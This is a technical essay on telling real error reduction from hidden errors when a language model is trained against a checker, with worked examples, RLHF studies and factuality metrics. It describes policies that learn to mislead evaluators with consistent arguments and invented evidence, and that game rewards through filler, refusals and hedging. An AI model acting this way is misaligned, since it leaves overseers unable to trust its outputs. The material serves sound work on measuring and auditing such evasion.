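Suppose a policy makes 200 errors on a fixed set of prompts, all in claims that the checker can judge. The checker catches 95% of the 100 easy errors and 30% of the 100 hard ones, so it flags 125 errors and misses 75.

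In case A, training removes 90 of the easy errors and changes nothing else. In case B, the same 90 errors become hard ones. For example, a contradiction that revealed a wrong answer might disappear while the answer stays wrong.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors | Flagged | Hidden | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 200 | 125 | 75 | 62.5% |
| Case A | 10 | 100 | 110 | 39.5 | 70.5 | 36% |
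| Case B | 10 | 190 | 200 | 66.5 | 133.5 | 33% |

Recall falls by nearly the same amount in both cases. The number of flags falls by 68% in case A and 47% in case B, and either would look like progress on a chart. But the true number of errors falls by 45% in case A and doesn't fall in case B. Testing the checker on easy and hard errors separately wouldn't distinguish the cases either, because only the mix of errors has changed, and the checker still catches 95% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones.

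The number of hidden errors does separate the two cases. It falls slightly in case A, from 75 to 70.5, and rises to 133.5 in case B.

If E is the number of true errors and s is the recall, the number of hidden errors is E(1 − s). Writing E′ and s′ for the values after training, hidden errors fall only if

E′/E < (1 − s)/(1 − s′)

In case A the right-hand side is 0.375/0.641, or about 0.585. True errors had to fall by more than 41.5% for hidden errors to fall, and they fell by 45%. The further recall drops, the more true errors training has to remove before hidden errors fall.

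### When the count of hidden errors misleads

The example held the prompts fixed, which matters because harder prompts can also lower the checker's recall. Suppose a developer gives the same policy harder prompts, and the number of hard errors doubles to 200. The checker now passes 145 errors instead of 75, and its recall drops to 52%. By the criterion above, this looks like hiding, even though the policy hasn't changed.

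Recall seems to depend on the task in this way. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had language models search mathematical proofs for errors. With eight runs per proof, their verifiers found around 90% of the wrong steps in AI-written solutions to competition problems. On research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, verifiers built on the same model found only about 60% of the known errors. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks count errors differently. But the papers' authors weren't training against a language model, so evasion isn't needed to explain the lower figure.

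Training runs often move to harder tasks as the policy improves. To compare hidden errors over such a run, a developer needs to set aside some prompts at the start and give them to both the earlier and later policies. Longer answers cause a similar problem, since an answer with twice as many claims tends to contain twice as many hidden errors. The undetected-error rate is a fairer comparison than the total number of hidden errors because it is measured per claim.

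Most training runs will probably mix the two cases. Suppose that training removes 80 of the 90 easy errors and makes the other 10 hard to catch. The policy now makes 120 errors instead of 200, but hidden errors rise from 75 to 77.5. Each easy error that becomes hard to catch adds 0.65 hidden errors on average, while each one that training removes subtracts only 0.05, because the checker was already catching nearly all of the easy errors.

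Whether that run was worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged errors. If an editor corrects every flagged claim before publication, readers see only the hidden errors and are slightly worse off than before. If nobody corrects anything, readers see all the errors, but they are much better off because there are fewer in total. A rise in hidden errors on fixed prompts shows that the policy is making more errors that the checker misses, not that training did more harm than good.

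A falling count of hidden errors can also mislead. If training removes 60 of the hard errors but turns 50 easy ones into hard ones, the number of hidden errors falls from 75 to 65.5, even though a quarter of the original errors have become harder to catch. The developer could detect this only by checking, for each prompt the earlier policy got wrong, whether the later policy's answer is right, wrong and flagged, or wrong and passed. Since a policy's answers to the same prompt vary, some prompts would move between these groups by chance. A second set of answers from the earlier policy would show how many prompts move without any further training.

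A later section covers how to estimate hidden errors from a sample of passed outputs.

The cause of the newly hidden errors is harder to determine. A more capable policy might stop contradicting itself but still take the wrong approach to a problem, which makes its error harder to spot even if nothing in the reward favours fooling the checker. This still counts as detection evasion, and hidden errors rise just as in case B. One way to test whether gaps in the checker caused the change is to train a second policy on a reward without those gaps and see whether its errors become equally hard to catch.

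### An experiment with human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues made this comparison with human judges in an early study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a reward model usually learns to imitate people's judgments, and the policy then trains against that reward model.

In the first of two tasks, based on the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the second, the policy wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them. The question-answering policy started from Llama-2-7B and the programming policy from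 DeepSeek-Coder-7B, each first fine-tuned on examples of its task.

For question answering, Wen and colleagues trained one policy against a task-specific reward model and another against a general reward model built from users' preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, they designed the reward to imitate a hurried reviewer. Their evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the set.

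The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per dataset, without knowing which model had produced them. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
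|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more of the outputs after training, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. In the terms used here, the evaluators' recall fell from 59% to 35%, from 53% to 30% and from 70% to 52%.

The approval rates for wrong outputs cover only questions that both models got wrong. Without that restriction, the result could have been an instance of case A, with the trained model having learned to answer the easy questions and giving wrong answers only where people find it hard to tell right from wrong. Comparing the same questions rules this out. It also fixes the number of errors, so any fall in recall means more hidden errors. For every 100 of these questions, hidden errors rose from 41 to about 65 for the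 first policy in the table.

The restricted rates describe questions that were difficult for both models, so they may not match the rates for all wrong answers. The restriction also leaves only about 100 questions for each comparison. But combined with the nearly flat correctness, the result fits case B well. If training had removed many errors, the rise in approval for the rest might have been acceptable.

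Wen and colleagues also checked whether the evaluators had put in less effort after the model was trained, and found they hadn't. The students spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes when judging the trained model, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten evaluators (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for both question-answering setups).

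The control policies trained on the true reward, which was 1 only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Evaluators judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. The policies became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval of wrong outputs rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards, so reinforcement learning by itself doesn't explain most of the effect.

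The control is more convincing for programming than for question answering. In question answering, the true reward depended only on which answer the policy chose, so the policy had no incentive to improve its arguments. Wen and colleagues report that the arguments were generally unconvincing and that evaluators often said they were unsure. This shows that a policy doesn't become persuasive without a reward for persuasion, but it is only weak evidence about whether a policy that learned to argue well would also make errors that are harder to catch. In programming, the true reward applied to the whole program, and evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

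Some of the programs also suggest that the model was not simply getting better at the task. In one example both programs were wrong, but the trained model's passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's passed 58%. Yet the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's programs often failed the first one. In other published examples, the trained model's program passed more of the full set. Wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic after training, which made them harder to read. In question answering, the untrained model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, whereas the trained model argued consistently for the wrong answer and made up more plausible evidence.

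Few people could read a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, so the evaluators probably had to rely heavily on the model's argument. With an hour per question they would presumably have caught more, but the study didn't vary the time or the evaluators' skill. The models were also small by current standards. The direction of the change seems to be the finding most likely to carry over, because the rewards had the same weaknesses as the evaluators and human reviewers elsewhere are also short of time.

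### Later evidence on newly hidden errors

Later experiments with automated judges have found newly hidden errors in some settings but not in others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a judge model graded medical answers against rubrics, crediting each criterion it judged an answer to meet. A panel of stronger models checked those credits. When the judge was weak, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel found unmet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

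This measure directly shows where the improvement came from. By the end of training with the weak judge, only about one in three newly credited criteria was a real gain. The measure doesn't give the total number of hidden errors, though, and according to the survey, some of its central results, including this one, rest on a single training run or a single pairing of policy and judge.

In another experiment in the survey, researchers trained a policy against a model that scores individual reasoning steps. When they rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. If the rephrasing preserved the reasoning, a large part of the gain came from wording. By contrast, hidden errors didn't become more common in the MBPP run described earlier.

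### Do stronger models hide their errors?

Gupta and Joshi also cite a result in which a verifier's recall, the share of wrong answers it rejected, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model producing the answers got stronger. They offer it as a sign that checkers may get worse as a policy improves, but note that the result comes from outside reinforcement learning.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 language models both to solve problems and to verify one another's solutions. Each verifier saw a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and reasoned before giving a verdict. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. The same trend appeared in knowledge questions and verbal reasoning, and with nearly every verifier.

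No model in this comparison was being trained against the verifier, so a reward for fooling it can't explain why the stronger solver's errors were harder to catch. Zhou and colleagues point to the kinds of error involved. A judge model checked nearly 99,000 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. These surface errors became rarer as solvers got stronger. Strong solvers more often made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

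That sounds like case A, but Zhou and colleagues used much the same safeguard as Wen and colleagues. They compared solvers only on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, and took one wrong solution per problem from each solver. This seems at first to rule out case A, because the problems are the same and each solver contributes the same number of errors.

Comparing recall on the same problem doesn't quite rule out harder remaining errors as the cause of a drop, because a solver can fail a problem once or 60 times in 64 attempts. Suppose a weak solver fails 40 times, 30 through an easy error and 10 through a hard one. With the recall figures from the worked example, the verifier catches 79% of these failures and passes 8.5 on average. A strong solver no longer makes the easy error and fails only 10 times, always through the hard one. The verifier now catches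 30% of the failures and passes 7. Recall has fallen even though the strong solver has no newly hidden errors and slightly fewer hidden errors in total.

Wen and colleagues' result is less open to this objection because their trained models were about as accurate as the untrained ones. If training had removed many easy errors, accuracy should have risen. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately compared solvers of different ability.

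So the drop in recall from 0.68 to 0.17 could fit either case, depending on how many errors each solver makes. If these recall figures held for all their errors, 32% of Llama's errors and 83% of Qwen's would be hidden. Qwen would then have fewer hidden errors overall only if its error rate was less than 0.32/0.83, or about 39%, of Llama's. If Llama got half the problems wrong, Qwen would have to get fewer than about 19% wrong.

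Another result from the study gives some support to the harmless reading. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B solved 10.3 percentage points more than Gemma2-9B. Among solutions that GPT-4o accepted, the larger model's lead shrank to 2.5 points. The verifier was much less useful for the stronger solver, as its lower recall would suggest. Even so, an accepted solution was slightly more likely to be right if the stronger model wrote it.

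The study mainly shows developers how far recall can fall without any pressure to evade the checker. If recall dropped 50 points during training, that would be a reason to count hidden errors, but the drop alone wouldn't be evidence that the policy had learned to exploit the checker.

### Proofs revised until a grader accepts them

The same problem arises on a small scale in some systems that write mathematical proofs. One copy of a model writes a proof, another copy grades it, and the system revises the proof in response to the grader's comments until the grader has no serious objections left. No training takes place, but the revisions still aim at the grader's approval. The grader has accepted every final proof, so its recall on the wrong ones is zero by construction. Recall on the final proofs therefore can't be used to distinguish removed errors from hidden ones.

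The important number is how many errors a careful outsider would find. Barkallah and colleagues give an idea of how many would remain after an honest revision. They collected 16 AI-written proofs of research-level results, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. A language model reading each proof in the ordinary way found 54% of these errors in a single run. Their method rewrites the proof as self-contained steps, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checks every step separately. It found 66% in one run and 71% with more runs. About a quarter of the errors each method reported in a single run did not match any the referees had found.

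Suppose a solver correctly repaired everything that the better method caught in one run. It would fix about 16 of the 24 errors and leave 8, all of which were hidden from the start. If referees then found 15 errors in the revised proofs, the revision must have introduced or disguised some. But with only 24 errors, each one changes recall by 4 points, so a benchmark of this size could detect only large changes.

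A revision loop can end up much further from the truth. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses a system that attempted 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. On 28 of them, it produced a proof that its own grader gave full marks five times in a row. Most of those proofs were completely wrong according to a separate grader that had a reference solution. Dang and colleagues attribute this finding to Luong and colleagues, who created the benchmark.

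The revisions produced a modest improvement, far smaller than the internal grades would suggest. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report that under expert grading, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone earned 17.6% of the available points on this set of problems and the revision system built on it earned 24.8%.

It is less clear how much of the remaining error was newly hidden. Dang and colleagues suspect that repeated feedback leads the solver to polish a flawed proof until the grader misses the flaw, a dead end they call a *cognitive well*. But they also traced the false acceptances to a loophole in the grader's instructions. In their own single run of the system, they found only one wrong proof that the grader had accepted, though the automatic grader they used to check doesn't catch every such case. The error in that proof wasn't hidden, since the proof openly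 stated that it was incomplete and that the last step was missing.

Their alternative takes doubtful claims out of the proof and gives them to fresh copies of the model, which try to prove both each claim and its negation without seeing the argument that depends on it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 55% on the same benchmark. Without this step, it scored 34.3%, even when allowed at least as much computation. On one problem, the version without the step got stuck on a completely wrong proof that its own grader scored 6 out of 7.

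## The share of claims that can be checked

In the experiments on proofs, programs and reading comprehension, the checker judged every error, including the ones it passed. An error can also escape because the checker never judges the claim that contains it, and then the checker's recall makes no difference. This can happen most easily in long factual answers, because a program must identify an answer's claims before the checker can look them up, and that program can lose errors at several points.

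### From an answer to a score

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for most later metrics. It splits a generated biography into *atomic facts*, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. The small unit matters because sentences often mix true and false claims. ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 facts, and 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts.

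Wei and colleagues' Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), from 2024, checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia and is meant for topics beyond biography. Wei and colleagues also introduced a score that combines the share of an answer's facts that are correct (its precision) with the number that are correct. *HalluLens* (2025) summarises results in which Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but a combined score of only 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

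Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both methods treat every statement as something one could look up. SAFE, for example, extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". In their own metric, VeriScore, a language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence, with a few neighbouring sentences for context, and extracts only *verifiable claims*. These describe a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it. It skips advice, fiction and opinion. Each claim is then used as a Google query, and a language model decides from up to ten search results whether the claim is supported.

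If an answer contains T extracted claims and the evidence supports S of them, the score combines two quantities:

precision P = S/T

coverage R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

K is the number of supported facts an answer needs for full coverage, and is unrelated to the checkable share k. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of extracted claims in each domain. Papers call R "recall", but "coverage" avoids confusion with a checker's recall, which is unrelated. With K = 20, an answer with 15 supported claims out of 30 has a precision (P) of 50%, coverage of 75% and a score of 0.6. An answer with five claims, all supported, has a precision of 100% but scores only 0.4. The measured error rate is 1 − P, so a developer who tracks only that rate would prefer the second answer.

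### Where errors leave the count

Extraction is the first step at which an error can be missed. Song and colleagues' extractor found 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence when models continued passages from non-fiction books, and 0.03 per sentence in stories. An extractor should be selective in this way, but as a result, the form of a sentence determines whether it gets checked. For example, an extractor that skips advice would pick up the false claim "Antibiotics cure flu" but ignore "If you have flu, ask your doctor for antibiotics", which contains much the same mistake. Extractors also drop claims by accident. According to Song and colleagues, a step in SAFE that was meant to remove irrelevant claims removed verifiable ones too.

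Vague wording can make a claim impossible to check, even if the extractor keeps it. Song and colleagues' annotators couldn't verify that "a systematic review" on nicotine had appeared in a certain journal in 2019, because the claim didn't identify the review. Vagueness can also turn a wrong claim into a true one. If a policy replaces a wrong birthplace and year with the true but vaguer "born in England in the twentieth century", it removes the error and most of the information.

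Hedges are harder to classify. Given "some sources suggest that she studied in Vienna", an extractor might delete the hedge and leave the claim that she studied in Vienna. It might keep the hedge and produce a claim about what some sources suggest, which is nearly impossible to refute. Or it might treat the sentence as speculation and drop it. A developer can test how the system handles hedges by adding them to a few dozen claims known to be wrong and counting how many the checker still flags.

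FActScore averages only over the prompts that a model answers, so a refusal removes a whole answer from the score. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of prompts, while an older model, InstructGPT, declined 0.5%. ChatGPT scored 58.3% and InstructGPT 42.5%. If each refusal counted as zero, the scores would be 50.0% and 42.3%, and ChatGPT's lead would shrink from 15.8 points to 7.7. Min and colleagues warned that a model can raise its score by abstaining more or writing less.

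For many claims, the search finds no conclusive evidence. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 extracted claims against the search results. The evidence supported 176, contradicted 9 and was inconclusive for 135. The error rate is 45% if inconclusive claims count as errors and 4.9% if they are excluded. VeriScore counts them as unsupported.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked claims from the untrained model against a copy of Wikipedia and used the results to build two rewards. One uses a checklist of facts that a good answer should include, and the other uses a model that scores how truthful each claim is. They left claims with too little evidence out of both the checklist and the truthfulness model's training data. But the truthfulness model still has to score every claim the policy writes during training, including kinds of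 claim that had no labels in its own training data.

The number of claims that can be checked also depends on the source the checker uses. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) verified the same biographies twice, once with web search and once with each person's Wikipedia article. Precision was about twenty points lower with Wikipedia, which supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported.

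### What the uncheckable claims could contain

Suppose the checker makes no mistakes on the claims it can judge. It then finds errors in a fraction k·e_c of all claims. The remaining fraction, 1 − k, could be entirely right or entirely wrong, so the true error rate t must satisfy

k·e_c ≤ t ≤ k·e_c + (1 − k)

For the 320 claims above, k is 57.8%, and the true error rate could be from 2.8% to 45%. The two ways of treating inconclusive claims give such different results because they rest on opposite assumptions about where in that range the true rate falls.

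The same bounds show when a falling measured rate settles the matter. The table gives a starting point and two possible outcomes of training.

| | k | e_c | Lowest possible t | Highest possible t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 20% | 18% | 28% |
| After, same checkable share | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| After, smaller checkable share | 70% | 10% | 7% | 37% |

In the second row, the highest possible true rate after training is below the lowest possible true rate before it, so the true rate has fallen however many uncheckable claims are wrong. In the third row, the measured rate has also fallen, from 18% to 7%, but the ranges overlap and the true rate may have risen. If 20% of uncheckable claims were wrong before training, the true rate was 20%. It would now be higher if more than 43% of uncheckable claims were wrong, which could easily be the case if training had moved errors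 into those claims.

Even a rough estimate of e_u helps a great deal. If an expert with more time than the checker showed that between 10% and 30% of the uncheckable claims in the third row were wrong, the range would narrow to between 10% and 16%, which is below any rate possible before training.

A metric that counts unsupported claims as errors, as VeriScore does, reports the upper bound. This is the safer choice for a training reward, because a policy gains nothing by writing claims that nobody can look up, so long as the extractor catches them. However, the metric also wrongly rejects more claims that are true but obscure. In Amatya and colleagues' paper, two authors labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims that VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of its rejections. They counted claims that the evidence didn't settle as unsupported, so many of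 the rejected claims did have evidence behind them. A policy trained on such verdicts would presumably learn to prefer well-documented facts to obscure ones.

### Filler

Filler, meaning claims that are true but irrelevant, lowers the error rate without hiding any errors, as in the padding example earlier. It tends to be general facts that are easy to look up, so the checkable share may even rise, and a developer who watches only k would see nothing wrong.

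Metrics differ in whether they penalise irrelevant claims. Min and colleagues' annotators marked irrelevant facts separately, and the published percentages add up only if those facts counted against the model. VeriScore gives a supported claim full credit even if it is irrelevant to the question.

Chen and colleagues measured what happens when training rewards precision of this kind. Their full reward for an answer with F supported claims out of T was

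F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·w

where w is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards precision, the second detail and the third relevance and general quality. The extra 1 in the first denominator also gives a small advantage to longer answers: one supported claim out of one earns 0.5, while fifty out of fifty earn 0.98.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of these terms and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's.

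| Terms in the reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | n/a |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
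| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, yet the answers won only 43.5% of comparisons. Adding supported claims can't explain most of that gain, because the number of unsupported claims more than halved. To reach the same precision with 22.1 unsupported claims, an answer would have needed about 51 supported ones, and the average answer had 30. But some of the new supported claims were less relevant to the question.

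When Chen and colleagues added the detail term, precision rose by another 4.8 points, but the number of unsupported claims also went up slightly. This second gain was due to dilution, as they found more general, correct statements in the answers that didn't address the question. The win rate dropped to 36.9%.

Adding the relevance term instead raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. The headline gain of 23.1 points comes from this version, which gives the detail term no weight. With all three terms, a small weight on detail added a few more supported facts, and a larger weight brought the filler back. The whole comparison relies on automated judges, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, although they used different models for training and evaluation.

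### Five methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five published methods for making models more factual, including Chen and colleagues' method, which they call FactGRPO. They reran each method in roughly its original setup, then used all five to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the results on four datasets. Two datasets, one of biographies and one of general factual instructions, called for long answers, which they graded with VeriScore. The other two, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, consist of short questions.

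None of the published results reproduced in full, and no method gave a consistent, significant improvement over the base model. Two methods did show significant gains on long answers. FAITH had higher precision on biographies once irrelevant claims were removed, but its biographies averaged three words and 0.4 supported claims. FactGRPO's F1@K on biographies, also without irrelevant claims, was 0.342 compared with the base model's 0.325, but that gain was significant only with K set to 20, not 23.

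Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. For every method that wrote long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on the general instructions. In one FactGRPO biography, of a humorist called Shaolin, the model wrote that it might not have information about him, then described the Shaolin Temple. The answer scored 0.84 out of 1 for factual precision. It came from a first run whose reward had no relevance term, but that term is worth at most 0.1 in the full reward and made little difference in a second run.

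These figures don't show that training caused the filler. When irrelevant claims were removed, the untrained model's precision also fell, by 7 points on biographies and 13 on the general instructions, compared with 4 and 15 for FactGRPO. The drops are also upper bounds, because the model that judged relevance was often too strict. Human annotators confirmed only 55% of the claims it labelled irrelevant. FactGRPO also got about a tenth of the training that Chen and colleagues used, so its weak result is little evidence of what the full recipe would do. The best-supported finding is that the reward favoured filler, since it rose with the number of irrelevant claims in an answer.

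One reproduction did look like real progress. The released model for the FactAlign method, tested in its original setup, made about as many claims per answer as its base model (45 compared with 46), whereas trimming or padding the answers would have changed that number noticeably. Unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer, and supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4.

The released model for KnowRL, another method, scored 5.71% on 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 2.00%, which is similar to the published result. But the score counts only attempted questions, and refusals rose from 10.2% of questions to 93.0%. Correct answers fell from 9 out of 449 attempts to 2 out of 35.

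### Rewards that ignore extra content

Rubrics leave a different kind of gap. The usual reward is the weighted share of a rubric's criteria that an answer meets. Anything in the answer that no criterion covers is uncheckable in practice, even if a web search could show it to be false in seconds. In RubricHub, a widely used collection, 90.2% of criteria require something to be present and only 8.6% require something to be absent.

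Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical questions. Rubric coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, and answers became almost four times as long. The share of sentences that were both necessary and factually correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. Because the answers were also longer, they contained roughly five times as much wrong or unnecessary text. GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's in 3.1% of comparisons. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also found that judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

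Ryu and colleagues' solution is to score every sentence. Each rubric criterion has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it, so if five sentences make the same point, each gets a fifth. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit passes a threshold, and a separate check decides whether it is factually correct. The reward is the harmonic mean of rubric coverage and the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. With this reward, coverage still reached 32.5%, that share rose to 53.2%, and the answers won 68.0% of comparisons.

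A simpler fix, adding two criteria to every rubric, raised the share of good sentences only from 25.5% to 27.6%. One criterion required all content to be necessary and the other required every claim to be correct. They were two criteria among many, and each was judged once for the whole answer, so a second false claim brought no further penalty. The sentence-level scores also have weaknesses. Ryu and colleagues found that the training grader's judgments correlated with the majority view of three stronger models at 0.70 for factual correctness, but at only 0.53 for necessity when the grader judged it directly. Because of that poor agreement, they developed the credit scheme.

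### What to record during training

Most of these problems are visible in simple counts, if the developer records them at each checkpoint on a fixed set of prompts.

| Quantity | Change to look out for |
|---|---|
| Claims per answer | A fall suggests trimming, and a rise with no fall in errors suggests padding |
| Checkable share | A fall widens the range of possible true error rates |
| Refusals | A rise flatters any score that leaves them out |
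| Hedged claims | A rise may mean that the extractor is dropping more claims |
| Supported claims per answer | A fall while precision rises means that answers are losing content |
| Relevant share of supported claims | A fall means more filler |

The developer should also log the number of unsupported claims per answer. To calculate the checkable share, the developer needs to count the claims that the checker can't judge, but VeriScore's extractor discards many of them before the count. The developer can instead extract every claim, as FActScore does, and then label each one as checkable or not.

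Small changes in these numbers may be noise. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore's extractor twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. When they tested FactAlign, they scored one unchanged model twice and the results differed by 1.5 points, more than half the gain they were trying to measure. They solved this by scoring the old and new models' answers to the same prompts in a single session. Scoring conventions affect the numbers even more. FAITH's precision on the general instructions was 10% if answers with no claims counted as zero and 78% if they were left out.

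### When hedging and refusing are honest

A model should say when it doesn't know something, so refusals and hedges can be improvements as well as ways to make a score look better. KnowRL's released model gave 407 fewer wrong answers than its base model and only 7 fewer correct ones, a trade many users would accept.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, argue for leaving out doubtful content. They used VeriScore to label the steps in a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then had GPT-5 rewrite each answer using only the reliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised VeriScore's measure of factuality from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers added nothing new. Models trained on these examples learned to label their own reasoning and answer accordingly. With some further training, Qwen3-4B's average F1@K on five benchmarks rose from 60.6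 to 66.1. A baseline that taught the model to abstain lowered it to 37.9, so leaving doubtful content out of an answer evidently does much less harm to the score than refusing to answer.

It is hard to distinguish a model that withholds claims because it doesn't know the answer from one that withholds them whether or not it knows. The relevant property is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. To test refusals, a developer can make the model answer the questions it declined and grade the answers. If they are wrong far more often than the answers it volunteered, the refusals reflect gaps in its knowledge.

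Amatya and colleagues' figures allow a crude version of this test. The table shows results on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, calculated from their published rates. FLAME is another of the five methods.

| | Refused | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 812 | 34 | 154 | 18.1% |
| FLAME | 851 | 32 | 117 | 21.5% |
| FactGRPO | 414 | 52 | 534 | 8.9% |

FLAME attempted 39 fewer questions than the base model and gave 37 fewer wrong answers and 2 fewer correct ones. Refusing 39 more questions at random would have removed about 7 correct answers, so the extra refusals seem to have been mostly on questions the model would have got wrong. These numbers are small, though. KnowRL's are too small to support any conclusion, because a model that kept 35 of its original 449 answers at random would retain two or more of the 9 correct ones about 15% of the time.

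FactGRPO, by contrast, answered far more questions than the base model and gave more than three times as many wrong answers. It still ranked first on the study's combined score for short questions, which averages accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones, so a score can evidently reward guessing as well as declining to answer.

Hedges need a slightly different test. If a policy hedged at random and the extractor dropped every hedged claim, the error rate among the remaining claims wouldn't change. For that rate to fall, the policy must hedge wrong claims more often than right ones. Its hedges may track what is false, or only what the checker would flag. Errors that the checker misses can help show which. A policy that hedges according to its actual uncertainty should hedge many of those errors too, while a policy that has adapted to the checker would state them with full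 confidence.

Luo and colleagues' method is open to this doubt because its reliability labels come from VeriScore, which can give a true but obscure statement the same label as a false one. Their main results also use VeriScore. Ruling out the doubt would require removing the hedges from a sample of claims, having a judge with better evidence grade them, and comparing the error rates of hedged and plain claims before and after training.

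## Auditing with a stronger verifier kept out of training

Counts of claims, refusals and hedges show how a policy's answers have changed, but not whether the claims that pass the checker are right. A developer can test this by having a stronger, held-out verifier grade the same answers and comparing its verdicts with the checker's. Because the verifier is held out, training can't directly reward the policy for getting errors past it.

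### Running the audit

The developer chooses a fixed set of prompts and keeps them out of training. At regular intervals during the run, the developer saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, and has it answer these prompts. The checker and the held-out verifier both grade the answers. They should get the same instructions and use the same rule for turning verdicts into a score, so that any difference between the scores comes from the judges. The developer then plots both scores and the gap between them over the course of training.

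This kind of plot goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and optimised policies against the imitations. The policies' scores from the imitations kept rising, while their scores from the original model, called gold scores, rose at first and then fell.

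If the checker and the verifier both find fewer errors, the improvement is probably real. If only the checker does, the policy has probably learned to satisfy the checker. But the gap between the verifier's error count and the checker's can be misleading on its own, because it equals the errors the checker misses minus the false alarms it raises. The table gives an example with 1,000 claims.

| | Wrong, according to the verifier | Flagged by the checker | Flagged by both | Missed | False alarms | Gap |
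|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 160 | 150 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| After training | 120 | 80 | 50 | 70 | 30 | 40 |

The gap stays at 40 claims, but the checker misses 70 errors instead of 50, and its recall has dropped from 75% to 42%. A developer who keeps both judges' verdicts on every claim can see this and calculate the checker's recall and false-alarm rate at each checkpoint. These estimates assume the verifier's verdicts are correct, so they are only as accurate as the verifier.

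### What makes a verifier stronger

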